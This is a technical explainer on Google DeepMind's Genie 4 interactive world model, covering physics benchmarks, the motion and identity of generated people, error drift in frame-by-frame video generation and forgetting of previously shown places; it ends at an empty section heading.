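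Scores have continued to rise. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 62.6% without retraining the video model. The system generates several possible continuations and uses a second model, trained to predict video in compressed form, to favour the most physically plausible ones. This would be difficult to do in Genie 4, because a real-time model has only about 42 milliseconds per frame and generating several candidates multiplies the computation.

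Someone could run Genie 4 on the one-frame version of the Physics-IQ benchmark by giving it the image and a description and pressing no keys. DeepMind researchers helped create Physics-IQ, but the company hasn't published a score for Genie 4.

### Balls that fall too slowly

*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) measured gravity in generated videos directly and found that objects consistently fell too slowly. In one model, the implied gravity was 1.81 m/s², only slightly stronger than the Moon's. Under that gravity, a ball dropped from 2 metres would take about 36 frames to land, instead of 15.

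The researchers tried rescaling time in case the models had the right physics but the wrong playback speed, as in slow motion. This didn't fix the errors, because the implied gravity varied too much from video to video. The models also failed a test that doesn't depend on the strength of gravity or the size of the scene, in which the researchers compared the fall times of two balls dropped from different heights.

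Extra training on just 100 clips of a single falling ball partly corrected the error, raising the model's implied gravity to 6.43 m/s², or 65% of the real value. The improvement carried over to two-ball drops and to balls on slopes, which weren't in the extra training. This suggests that at least some physical errors come from a model's training data rather than from a fixed limit of learning from video.

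Benchmarks for interactive world models have mostly tested things other than physics. *Matrix-Game* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for models that imitate Minecraft, with a category called "physical rule understanding". This category measures whether objects and scenery stay consistent as the player moves, so a model could do well on it and still make every ball fall at half the proper rate.

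### Learned physics or a physics engine?

The best argument for learned physics is its range. Genie 4 generates cloth, water, smoke and breaking objects, whereas a game studio typically needs a different method for each. Semafor's *DeepMind’s new AI Genie 3 could change physics modeling* (2025) praised the water in demonstrations of the previous model, where waves crashed against a barrier and threw up spray. A conventional simulation of such a splash may have to track millions of particles. A model that generates the same amount of data for every frame probably needs about as much computation for a stormy sea as for a watermelon on a plinth.

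Conventional engines aren't always accurate either, since games often simplify their physics to run faster or be more fun. Learned physics has also improved quickly, with Physics-IQ scores rising from about 30% to over 60% in roughly a year.

A physics engine's main advantage is control. Its programmer can set gravity to 9.81 m/s² and a ball's mass to 2 kilograms, and can read off the ball's speed at any moment. 雷峰网 similarly argues that a physics engine updates positions, velocities and contacts by explicit rules, whereas a coherent generated video doesn't prove that the contacts and forces behind it make sense. A Genie 4 user can type that a ball is heavy, but DeepMind describes no way to set its mass. Because generation starts from random noise, the same push can have different results on different runs.

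How much this matters depends on how the video is used. A filmmaker planning a shot can tolerate a ball that takes 20 frames to fall, but a robot that learned to catch from such videos would close its hand almost a fifth of a second after the real ball hit the floor.

雷峰网 suggests starting from the same scene each time and changing only one action, to see whether the outcome changes as it should. Popular AI recommends repeating a collision under different conditions and counting the failures over many runs, including runs that make the model look bad. Developers now have access to Genie 4, so they could try a simple version of this by generating a ball falling from one, two and four storeys above the ground, twenty times each. If the storeys are equally tall and air resistance is small, the fall times should be in the ratio 1 : 1.41 : 2. At Google's price of $6.05 a minute, sixty ten-second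 runs would cost about $60.

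## How natural are the people, and do they stay the same people?

Genie 4's people probably move more naturally than Genie 3's, but DeepMind hasn't published any measurements of how they move or how well they keep their identity. The evidence again consists of claims and short demonstrations. Some mistakes would also be hard to notice, such as the model replacing one passenger in a crowd with another, which could happen without any single frame looking wrong.

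On its product page, DeepMind says Genie 4's characters "move – and behave – naturally". Gangwar reported a stronger claim, that people also respond organically to their environment. In the Chinese press report *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*, 喻 (2026) listed more natural human movement among the improvements over Genie 3.

### The demonstrations

The most demanding demonstration is set on a crowded railway platform in rural Japan in the 1980s, where people stand, walk, board a red train and wait with luggage. The prompt individually describes only a railway inspector in a dark navy uniform, who stands close to the camera. If the camera turns away and back, the model can restore the uniform from the prompt, but not the inspector's face. For the passengers, details such as one woman's green coat are recorded only in earlier frames.

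Another demonstration follows an extravagantly dressed man through the corridors backstage at a musical theatre, past performers who are putting on makeup and adjusting their costumes. The prompt specifies a handheld camera that moves alongside and behind him. His face is out of view while the camera is behind him, and the model has to generate the same face again when the camera catches up. The walls also have mirrors, which should show the same man from a different side at the same moment.

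The saxophonist on his floating platform is an easier case because he stays in one place, there is nobody to confuse him with, and the opening picture shows what he looks like. DeepMind asked for breathing, finger movements and gentle swaying. The finger movements would be a good test, but his fingers are too small to judge. If he fills half the height of a 720-pixel frame, each finger is about three pixels wide, so viewers can't tell whether he is playing the notes they hear.

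Several other demonstrations show little of anyone's body. The skiing and dragon-riding clips are in first person, and the dragon prompt forbids showing any of the rider except the hands. These clips are therefore weak evidence of how well Genie 4 simulates whole-body movement.

### What Genie 3 could do with people

Genie 3 sometimes generated people who appeared to walk backward, according to *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations*. DeepMind didn't include this in its list of limitations at launch, though it did say there that interactions between several independent agents were still hard to model.

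A week after Genie 3 launched, Parker-Holder, who co-led the project, told a16z speedrun that more dynamic scenes tended to work less well and that "the motion tends to reduce" (*Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*). The team planned to fix this.

Generated people can look more natural just because they move less. A platform full of motionless commuters could look flawless even if the model simulated walking badly. A fair comparison of Genie 3 and Genie 4 would require counting how many people walk in each video as well as how many walk badly.

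### Anatomy and gait

An adult takes roughly 110 steps a minute, so a step lasts about 13 frames at 24 frames per second. During those frames, the knees have to bend at the right moments, the arms have to swing opposite the legs, and every bone has to keep its length. Game characters usually have a stored skeleton with fixed bone lengths, so a 45-centimetre thigh stays 45 centimetres long. Genie 4 reportedly stores no 3D objects, so it has to generate a thigh of the right length in every frame.

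When a person walks in side view, one leg also hides the other at every step, and the model then has to continue each leg's movement correctly. If it mixes up the legs, the person may seem to step twice with the same foot.

Walking backward may have a similar cause. A person in mid-stride looks much the same walking forward or backward, so only the order of the frames shows the direction. If the model generates a believable series of leg positions but moves the body the wrong way across the platform, the person appears to walk backward even though each frame looks normal.

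These mistakes can appear within a second or two, so they depend little on the length of the session or the model's memory.

### Contact

A walking person's foot stays on the ground for about 0.65 seconds at a time, or 16 frames, while the body moves forward at around 1.4 metres per second, or 6 centimetres per frame. The model therefore has to keep that foot completely still while the rest of the person moves. If the foot drifts at even a tenth of the body's speed, it slides 9 centimetres during each step, and the person appears to skate.

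Hands are harder, because they cover the things they touch. In the robotics demonstration, as 喻 described it, Genie 4 generates a video of Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo playing checkers. When the robot's fingers close around a piece, they hide at least part of it. The model has to remove the piece from its old square, move it with the hand and make it reappear on the new square. It could easily leave a copy behind. A game engine would avoid this by storing each piece as a single object with one position.

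When people touch, the model has to keep track of whose limbs are whose. In a hug, four arms overlap in a small part of the picture, and each performer should still have the right arms when they separate. Performers should also affect each other's balance, so if one leans on another's shoulder, the second should brace a little, even though the force is invisible.

### Identity

A person keeps their identity if they have the same face, build and clothes whenever they come back into view. If the camera has only followed a red-haired woman from behind, for example, the model can give her any plausible face when she first turns around, but it has to show the same face after that.

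A person's clothes can change even while the person is in view. In one demonstration, a motorcyclist seemed to gain a helmet. DeepMind warns that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer simulations, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene. It doesn't say whether people change sooner than buildings or furniture.

People are harder to check for consistency than furniture because they can move while the player is looking away. A bench should still be there when the player turns back, but a passenger walking at 1.4 metres per second could be 14 metres away after ten seconds, or have boarded a train. If the passenger is gone, the player can't tell whether they left or the model failed to keep them in the world.

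### Why a crowd is the hardest test

Popular AI pointed out that in the railway demonstration, generating "another plausible commuter" isn't enough if the original one has disappeared. Suppose a man in a grey suit walks behind a pillar 60 centimetres wide. At normal walking speed, he passes it in a little over 0.4 seconds, or about 10 frames. If a different man in a grey suit comes out on the other side, the world hasn't stayed consistent, even if the new man has a normal face and walk and is where a passenger should be.

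A short memory window can't explain such a swap, because the man was out of view for less than half a second and even Genie 2 could usually remember about 10 seconds. The model probably still has the frames that show him, but it also has to match the right details in them to the person now emerging.

Those details may be very small. If a passenger fills a quarter of the frame's height, their face is about 16 pixels wide. The autoencoder then compresses the picture. DeepMind hasn't published by how much, but with an eightfold reduction in each direction, which is common in image generators, the face would be about two cells wide in the latent frame. That is enough to produce a believable face, but perhaps not to distinguish one middle-aged man from another.

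Crowds also give the model more chances to fail. Imagine that it restores a person correctly 98% of the time after something has blocked them from view. With one character who disappears twice during a session, the chance of no mistakes is 96%. With 30 passengers who each disappear twice, there are 60 chances to fail, and if these are independent the probability of getting every one right is

$$0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$$

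The same model would usually keep the lone character the same but replace at least one passenger on the platform with someone else. The 98% figure is hypothetical because nobody has published one for Genie 4.

The training objective only partly prevents people from changing identity. In real video, a man who walks behind a pillar comes out as the same man, so training rewards the model for restoring him. But if the model can't identify which details belong to him, many different people become reasonable predictions, and the random noise at the start of each frame helps determine which one appears.

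### How to measure people in generated video

VBench-2.0 (2025), a benchmark for video generators, scores anatomy, clothes and identity separately. This is useful because a model can be good at one and bad at another. For example, a man with six fingers can keep the same face throughout a video.

A common way to measure identity is to run a face-recognition network on the video. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, or vector, and produces similar vectors for pictures of the same person. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the vectors for two frames, their similarity is

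$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert\,\lVert e_2 \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when the faces are unrelated.

Comparing each frame with the first clear view of a person would catch gradual changes in the face that comparing neighbouring frames can miss. A cosine similarity of 0.9999 between neighbouring frames corresponds to an angle of 0.8 degrees between the vectors representing the face. If every change went in the same direction, the angle from the first frame would reach 90 degrees after 111 frames, and the face would have become a different person's in less than five seconds.

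Identity is harder to score in crowds, because the software has to determine which faces should match. Tracking programs often use appearance to recognise a person who comes back into view. If one man walks behind a pillar and a different man comes out, the program may record that one person has left and another has arrived, in which case the swap doesn't count in the identity score. A 16-pixel face is also much smaller than the images that face-recognition networks usually work with.

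A model can also score well because its people face the camera and barely move, which makes them easy to keep recognisable. The reduced motion that Parker-Holder described in Genie 3 could therefore improve a model's score. Genie 4 would need a test in which people walk, turn and pass behind things while the user moves the camera. A standard set of short clips made from text prompts doesn't include a user who walks away and comes back. DeepMind's product page gives no results for Genie 4's people on either kind of test.

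### Responding to events and to each other

Genie 4's characters can now speak. Users can have them talk to each other or react to events around them, and the dialogue adapts as the scene changes, Gangwar reported. DeepMind's examples don't show how often a reaction fits the event, or whether a character can still answer sensibly about something the user said a minute earlier.

A video game can store a goal for each character. It might record, for example, that one passenger is waiting for the 4:15 train and will ignore the 4:05. A model that generates only frames doesn't store a goal for every passenger, so it has to infer their plans from the frames and text. A man with a suitcase who is facing the train doors will probably board. If he turns away instead, viewers can easily think of a reason, but if the doors open and nobody on a packed platform moves, the scene stops making sense.

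Interactions are harder to simulate because each person's next movement depends on someone else's. If a woman hands her suitcase to a porter, she should let go only once he has hold of it. The model generates both people in the same frame, so it can coordinate them, but it has to learn the timing from video. A platform with 30 people has 435 possible pairs, although most of them will ignore each other.

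In August 2025, DeepMind's Parker-Holder and Fruchter said that accurately modelling complex interactions between multiple independent agents was an ongoing research challenge. The Genie 3 product page still listed the problem in March 2026, and the Genie 4 page lists it too and adds interactions with users. DeepMind doesn't define "complex", so the model may be able to simulate passengers stepping around each other but not a card game. This limitation applies to the claim that characters behave naturally, since much of what people do in a crowd is a response to other people.

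"Independent agents" can also mean several users or AI systems, each controlling a character in the same world. Genie 4's product page describes no such shared mode. To support one, the model would have to generate a separate view for each participant and make the views agree. A game engine does this by drawing all the views from one stored scene. If Genie 4 generated each view in a separate rollout, a player might be waving on one screen and standing still on another.

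## Why do errors build up as a world runs longer?

A frame-by-frame model builds on frames it has already generated, which contain small errors. Each new frame can carry over the old errors and add its own, so the picture gradually departs from how the world looked at the start, or from anything in real video, a problem called drift. Colours often become too strong, textures turn blurry or too sharp, and movement may slow down and stop. Newer training methods have slowed drift considerably, but general-purpose models still drift somewhat in tests, and several of the methods reduce movement in the video.

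### Exposure bias

Developers usually train a frame-by-frame model by teacher forcing. They show it the frames of a real video up to a certain point, have it predict the next frame, and adjust the network if the prediction differs from the real one. They then use real frames again as the context for the following prediction. The model therefore never trains on continuing from its own imperfect frames, although that is mostly what it does during a session. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch exposure bias.

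Suppose the model makes a white wall slightly too yellow. In training this has no further effect, because the next frame starts from the real white wall. In a session, the yellowish wall becomes part of the context. Once the older frames drop out, the model has no record that the wall was white.

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes GameNGen, a model that imitates the shooting game DOOM at 20 frames per second. In a version without protection against drift, the picture deteriorated badly after only 20 to 30 frames, or 1 to 1.5 seconds, even though the player was standing still.

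Language models also continue from their own output, but they are less sensitive to tiny errors. A language model picks each word from a fixed list, so a slightly wrong number inside the network usually still leads to the same word, and the error disappears. A latent frame is made of continuous numbers, so every small error remains in it. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) notes that models that continue from their own output easily become unstable on continuous data such as video.

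How fast the errors add up depends on whether they point in the same direction. If a one-minute rollout contains 1,440 errors of equal size, the total is 1,440 times a single error when they all point the same way, but typically only about $\sqrt{1440} \approx 38$ times when their directions are random, because they partly cancel out. *LongForcing* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, compared 20 long videos from one model and found that the average values in the latent frames shifted in the same direction across the videos. This suggests that drift was partly systematic, at least in that model, which would explain why so many drifting videos end up with the same garish colours.

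Exposure bias is only one cause of these errors. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) reports that colour shifts and blurring occur even in models whose training removes this bias. *ABot-World-0* (2026) attributes the remaining drift partly to the fact that consulting a model's entire history for every frame would take too much computation.

### How fast errors can grow

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, encountered the same problem years earlier. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver trains only on views from the middle of the lane. If it strays towards the edge, it gets views that weren't in the recordings, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

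Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in 2010, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the learner makes a mistake in a situation that the expert would have reached, and $T$ the number of steps. In the worst case, everything after the first mistake also goes wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$ mistakes in total, so the expected number is at most

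$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

A run twice as long can therefore have about four times as many mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that shows close to this fourfold increase. A learner trains to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but must then use its own predictions. With an error rate of 0.1%, the example's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. If the learner always received the correct previous item, the expected numbers would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

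Training on the learner's own runs can reduce the growth in mistakes from quadratic to linear. In Ross and colleagues' method, the learner attempts the task, the expert states the right action for every situation the learner got into, and the developers add these answers to the training data and train again. After enough rounds, the number of extra mistakes is roughly at most $u\,T\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can steer back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if the car has gone over a cliff, which makes the bound quadratic again.

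Video generation fits these assumptions only loosely. No expert can supply the correct next frame after an error, because nobody has real footage of what should follow a frame in which a passenger has three arms. Many next frames are acceptable and most errors are slight, so a generated frame can't simply be marked right or wrong. The quadratic bound also stops being informative in long runs. With 1,440 frames and an error rate of 0.1%, it allows 2,074 mistakes, more than one per frame.

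Quadratic growth isn't inevitable either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that a learner can achieve linear growth from recordings alone. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same rule at every step. It also assumes that training penalises the learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Real video breaks the last assumption, because almost anything could appear when a person turns a corner. The paper also found that when the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

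The theory gives a good reason to train video models on their own output, but it can't predict how many seconds a given world will last.

### The chance of a visible break

A simpler calculation shows why doubling the length of a consistent world is hard. Suppose a running world has a constant chance of a visible break, such as a building changing shape. If $\lambda$ is the rate of breaks per second, the share of runs that are still unbroken after $t$ seconds is

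$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If 90% of runs last 60 seconds without breaking, and 90% of those last another 60, then 81% last 120 seconds. To raise that to 90%, the developers would have to halve the rate at which runs break. For 90% to last an hour, they would have to cut it to a sixtieth of the original rate.

| Length of run | Unbroken runs at the original rate | Average time between breaks needed for 90% |
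|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 90% | 9.5 minutes |
| 120 seconds | 81% | 19 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 9.5 hours |

The rate may also rise during a run. A frame at 100 seconds starts from a context with more accumulated errors than a frame at 10 seconds, so it is more likely to go wrong. If the rate rises in proportion to the elapsed time, the exponent grows with $t^2$, and a model with 90% survival at 60 seconds has $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ survival at 120 seconds. To keep 90% survival at 120 seconds, the developers would have to make the rate rise only a quarter as fast.

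Measured picture quality doesn't decline that steeply. *Disen-Forcing* (Yu, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in picture quality between the first and last parts of generated videos on a 100-point scale. For one widely used model, the gap was 7.2 points in 30-second videos and 12.7 in one-minute videos, slightly less than double. But picture quality can decline steadily while visible breaks become more frequent, such as when viewers notice a problem only once the errors pass a certain size.

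The average break rate can also fall over time even if every world becomes more fragile as it runs. Fragile worlds, perhaps a crowded station, break early, so the average increasingly reflects sturdier ones, perhaps an empty meadow.

### Noise in the training frames

Training a model on damaged frames can prepare it for imperfect ones. When Valevski and colleagues trained GameNGen, they added varying amounts of random noise to the past frames and gave the model the noise level as an input. The model learned to repair those frames rather than copy them exactly.

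The noise prevented the rapid drop in quality that otherwise came after 10 to 20 frames. The researchers also had people compare three-second clips from the real game with clips that GameNGen generated after five to ten minutes of play. The participants picked the real game 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although the researchers themselves could often tell the two apart within seconds.

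However, errors in DOOM are easy to correct. GameNGen trained on 70 million examples from this one game, which has a limited set of walls and monsters, so a yellowish wall is probably a mistake. Genie 4 has to generate any wall a user describes, including a yellow one, so the color is much weaker evidence of an error. DeepMind presumably knows the technique well, since Shlomi Fruchter, one of Genie 4's core contributors, co-authored the GameNGen study.

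Diffusion Forcing extends this idea from past frames to every frame in a training video. Chen and colleagues gave each frame its own random noise level and trained the model to remove the noise from all of them. During generation, they labelled the finished frames as slightly noisy so that the model would rely on them a little less. Their models of Minecraft and of a 3D maze remained stable for 1,000 frames, far longer than the training videos, while versions with ordinary training soon became unstable. But the networks were small, the game footage was simple, and the evidence for stability was example videos rather than scores.

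Random noise also doesn't look much like a model's real mistakes. It scatters in all directions, whereas the errors that *LongForcing* measured shared one direction. A model can become good at removing speckles and still not correct a slow shift toward orange across the whole picture.

### Training on the model's own rollouts

Huang and colleagues' Self Forcing method avoids this problem by training the model on its real mistakes. The model generates a five-second video from a text prompt, building each part on the parts it has already generated, as it does in use. There is no correct version of this video to compare it with frame by frame. Instead, a large pretrained video model partly fills the role of the missing expert by helping to estimate how the whole video should change to look more like the large model's own videos. The developers then adjust the smaller model accordingly.

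Generating a full video for every training step sounds like it would take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues limited this by using only four denoising steps and calculating corrections for only one of them in each frame. The main training took about an hour and a half on 64 GPUs.

They then compared Self Forcing with the older methods, using the same loss and the same number of denoising steps. One version of each model generated three latent frames at a time, and another generated one. Generating one frame at a time is a harder test because the model goes through the loop more often, and each pass can add an error. The table gives the total scores on VBench, a benchmark that combines video quality with how well the video matches the prompt.

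| Training method | Three latent frames at a time | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 82.3 | 78.1 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Self Forcing | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Self Forcing lost almost nothing in the harder version, which is strong evidence that exposure bias had caused much of the decline in the others. But these videos were only five seconds long, the same length as in training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still falls in much longer videos. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Self Forcing's quality gap grew from 7.2 to 12.7 points.

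Short training runs contain few examples of what goes wrong later. At the break rate in the survival example, fewer than 1% of five-second runs would break. Problems that take 30 seconds to develop would never appear, so training couldn't correct them.

Later methods therefore use longer rollouts. According to *LongForcing*, Self-Forcing++ has the model generate a long video, then checks short windows from it. This covers the later frames but can miss errors that are only apparent across the whole video. For example, if a woman's coat changes from red to orange to yellow over a minute, no five-second window contains an obvious mistake. *LongLive* (2025) describes training a model on its own rollouts of up to a minute, extended five seconds at a time.

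Some researchers try to get the same benefit without long rollouts. *AlayaWorld* (2026) explains that Stable Video Infinity adds the model's past errors to clean training frames, while Helios trains on histories with artificial drift. *SurgVista* (2026), a paper on a surgical world model, argues that stored errors come from other videos or older versions of the model, so they may not match the mistakes the current version makes.

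### Anchor frames and frozen motion

The first few frames of a rollout contain the least accumulated error. LongLive and a similar model called Rolling Forcing keep these frames in the context permanently, while other old frames drop out. If the colours start to shift, the model can still use the early frames as a reference for how the world should look.

Anchors greatly reduce drift, but they can also make the video nearly static. Yu and colleagues measured both effects by adding anchors to Self Forcing during training. The motion score runs from 0 to 100, and the drift score is the difference in picture quality between the start and end of the video.

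| Model | Drift, 30 s | Drift, 1 min | Motion, 30 s | Motion, 1 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 7.2 | 12.7 | 40 | 35 |
| Self Forcing with anchors | 3.4 | 3.1 | 36 | 36 |
| Rolling Forcing | 3.7 | 4.2 | 34 | 32 |
| LongLive | 3.7 | 3.7 | 43 | 44 |
| Disen-Forcing | 4.0 | 4.0 | 73 | 74 |

Self Forcing's motion score was already low in these long videos, which Yu and colleagues attribute largely to drift. The loss of motion from anchors is clearer at five seconds, before much drift has set in, where they cut the score from 65 to 37.

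The model can score well by copying the clean anchor frame. A person who stands still will look like that frame, whereas a person who dances gives the model many chances to make a mistake. The large model that guides the training doesn't prevent this, because it learned from video that includes many nearly motionless scenes and rates such scenes as likely.

Yu and colleagues then looked at which parts of the network use the anchors. A transformer contains many attention heads, small units that each select which parts of the context to use. Most heads mainly used the current frame and its neighbours, and only a minority used the first frames. When they blocked the 20% of heads that relied most on the first frames, the video visibly drifted within five seconds. Blocking the same number of other heads caused no visible drift.

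Disen-Forcing lets only those 20% of heads see the anchors. During training, it also adds a penalty if the motion changes depending on whether these heads can see the anchors. This doubled the motion score while keeping drift almost as low as with ordinary anchors, so the trade-off between motion and drift isn't inherent to frame-by-frame generation.

A model could do well on either the drift score or the motion score for bad reasons, so it is safer to look at both. Yu and colleagues note that drift measures favour videos in which little happens. *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) warns that a high motion score can come from a wandering camera or a corrupted picture.

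Anchors may also work less well in an explorable world than in a video clip. If a user starts in a snowy field and walks into a cabin, the first frames show a place that is no longer in view. They can still help with the general style, but not with the colour of the cabin's walls.

### Longer training and live corrections

Several methods from 2026 reduce drift without relying mainly on anchors. *LongForcing* changes only the last stage of training, where the large model evaluates about 20 seconds of the smaller model's output as a whole, up from five seconds. This addresses the coat that changes colour, at least if the change happens within 20 seconds. The paper's own drift score after 59 seconds fell from 67 to 32. In a blind comparison, people preferred videos from the model trained with 20-second spans 72% of the time and videos from the one trained with five-second spans 16% of the time.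 The rest were ties.

Increasing the training length didn't always help. Ten-second and fifteen-second training both gave worse overall scores on 30-second videos than five-second training did. The researchers retrained the large model used as the judge for each length, so some of the differences may come from the judge rather than the length.

*LongForcing* also shows snapshots from interactive runs of up to 24 hours. They show that the picture can stay recognisable for far longer than it could with the first version of Self Forcing, but not whether the user was still in the same world.

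The paper includes a rare measurement of Genie 3, from a benchmark of 60-second interactive runs called WorldRoamBench. Genie 3's drift score was 32.1, almost the same as LongForcing's 31.9, and Alibaba's HappyOyster did best with 20.6. These scores penalise a model for runs in which it didn't respond properly to the controls. If $D$ is the published score and $p$ the share of runs with working controls, the drift without this penalty is

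$$d = 100 - \frac{100 - D}{p}$$

For Genie 3, $p$ was 0.798, which gives a drift of about 15, compared with 18 for HappyOyster and 23 for LongForcing. By this measure, Genie 3's pictures drifted least, and its weaker score came from the controls. The comparison doesn't include Genie 4.

Another method, described in *Clean Forcing* (2026), adds a correction to an existing model without changing the original network. In 50-second videos, the original model's output worsened throughout, while the corrected model's output stabilised after about 10 seconds. The correction cut drift by 48% in an interactive world model without reducing motion. In a driving model, it cut drift by 60% but also reduced motion by 17%.

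*Cycle-World* (2026) uses a second model that predicts earlier frames from later ones. During training, this second model guides the main model towards videos that make sense in both directions, and during generation it corrects new frames. The researchers tested the method on 60-second videos. Correcting frames during generation takes extra computation, which is a problem for a real-time model.

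Progress has been fast. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) raised the motion score of Self Forcing's one-minute videos from 37 to 66 and their colour-stability score from 31 to 72. But most of these experiments use text prompts and no live user, so they leave out much of what happens in a Genie 4 session.

### User actions and text edits

A moving camera makes drift worse. If the camera stays still, the model can reuse most of the previous frame, but every step forward reveals new surfaces that it has to generate. *Clean Forcing* found no drift in one interactive world model when the camera was still. This fits DeepMind's warning about users moving around in Genie 4.

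Users also do things that are rare in the training data, such as spinning on the spot or walking into a wall for ten seconds. GameNGen, which learned from recordings of a program playing DOOM, made mistakes in parts of the game that the program hadn't explored. Even training on the model's own rollouts covers only some of what users might do. *LongForcing* fixes the sequence of actions before each training run starts, while real users react to what they see. If a door begins to look strange, many people will walk up to it, and it will then fill the screen and take up more of the context.

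The need to respond quickly to user input also limits which remedies are practical. Some methods reduce accumulated errors by denoising several upcoming frames together, so that later frames are already partly finished when the current one appears. Huang and colleagues point out that this delays the effect of the user's input, because the next few frames already exist in rough form when the user presses a key.

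Text edits cause a different problem. To save time, a transformer stores intermediate results for past frames in a cache instead of processing those frames again. In models like LongLive, these results also contain information from the text prompt used at the time. If the user asks for a sunny street to become stormy, the cache still biases the model towards sunshine.

LongLive deals with this by recalculating the cache when the prompt changes. The model processes the existing frames again with the new prompt, which removes what was left of the old prompt while preserving appearance and movement (*Past- and Future-Informed KV Cache Policy with Salience Estimation*, 2026). LongLive was also trained on such changes, with one new prompt in each 60-second training run, at a random time between 5 and 55 seconds.

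A user who types five changes in a minute goes well beyond that. Each edit has to change only what the user asked for, and any unintended change becomes part of the context for the next edit. Anchor frames can make this worse because they still show the sunny street after the storm has begun. DeepMind doesn't explain how Genie 4 handles edits.

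## Why does the model forget places it has already shown?

A model that generates video frame by frame can reproduce a place accurately only if it can still use the earlier frames of that place, or information saved from them. Using every past frame soon takes too much computation for a real-time model, so developers make the model drop, compress or select old frames. The best recent systems can reproduce a motionless scene fairly well after it has been out of view for a short time, but systems that reproduce places accurately tend to keep everything in them motionless.

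### Forgetting and drift

*Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2025) treats forgetting and drift as the two main problems of generating video frame by frame. Drift makes the picture worse, whereas a model that forgets can generate a perfect picture of the wrong place.

Suppose a player walks past a white house with a green door, goes around the block and comes back. The house may look yellowish and blurry if the model has drifted. If the model has forgotten the house, the player may instead find a brick one with a porch, sharp and well lit, and would notice the change only by remembering the first house.

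Tests of short-term prediction may not detect forgetting at all. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a model may predict the next few frames well and still fail at tasks that require recalling an object from earlier. *R2M-Bench* (2026) also points out that generating longer video doesn't guarantee that the world stays consistent.

Some models forget a place almost immediately. *Context as Memory* (Yu, Bai et al., 2025) reports that in Oasis, an early imitation of Minecraft, turning left and then straight back to the right produced a completely different scene.

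Drift and forgetting can be hard to tell apart in a video. Popular AI cites a viewer who noticed a castle tower in DeepMind's Genie 4 footage change from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40. The model forgot the tower if it left the picture and came back, but drifted if the tower was in view the whole time. DeepMind shortened its clips, so the real gap may have been longer than 11 seconds.

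Reducing forgetting can make errors build up faster, because a model that relies more on past frames also repeats more of the mistakes in them. Zhang and Agrawala compared two ways of treating past frames. When they added noise to the frames so that the model relied on them less, face consistency scored 77.9%, and picture clarity differed by 4.4 points between the start and end of a video. When they instead used classifier-free guidance, which Genie 2 applies to key presses, to make new frames follow past ones more closely, face consistency was 83.4%, but the difference in clarity was 7.4 points.

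### How a transformer uses past frames

A transformer cuts each latent frame into small patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers. To generate a new frame, it uses a calculation called attention, which compares the new frame's tokens with those in the context and takes information from the ones that match.

Each new token has a query $q$. Every context token $i$ has a key $k_i$, which the transformer compares with the query, and a value $v_i$, which holds the information to pass on. The result is a weighted average of the values:

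$$\text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. When the player returns to the white house, the tokens where the door belongs should have queries that match the keys from earlier frames of the door. Those frames then get most of the weight, and their values provide the door's green color.

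If those frames have left the context, their tokens no longer appear in the sum. The remaining weights still add up to 1, so the calculation runs normally, with no sign that anything is missing. The model uses whatever is left, such as the pavement, the neighbouring houses and the prompt, to generate a door that suits the street.

*The Past Frames the Future*, a survey of memory methods by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), explains that information can outlast the frames it came from if later frames carry it forward or the system stores it separately. For example, if a parked car's window reflected the green door and the car is still in the context, the model has a clue to what the door looked like.

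Having the right frames in the context isn't always enough, because the model must also have learned to use them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with several long-context methods, most of them from language models, including one that brings back old frames. The methods gave only limited help. The paper attributes this to video models being weak at learning from their context.

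### What DeepMind says about Genie 3's memory

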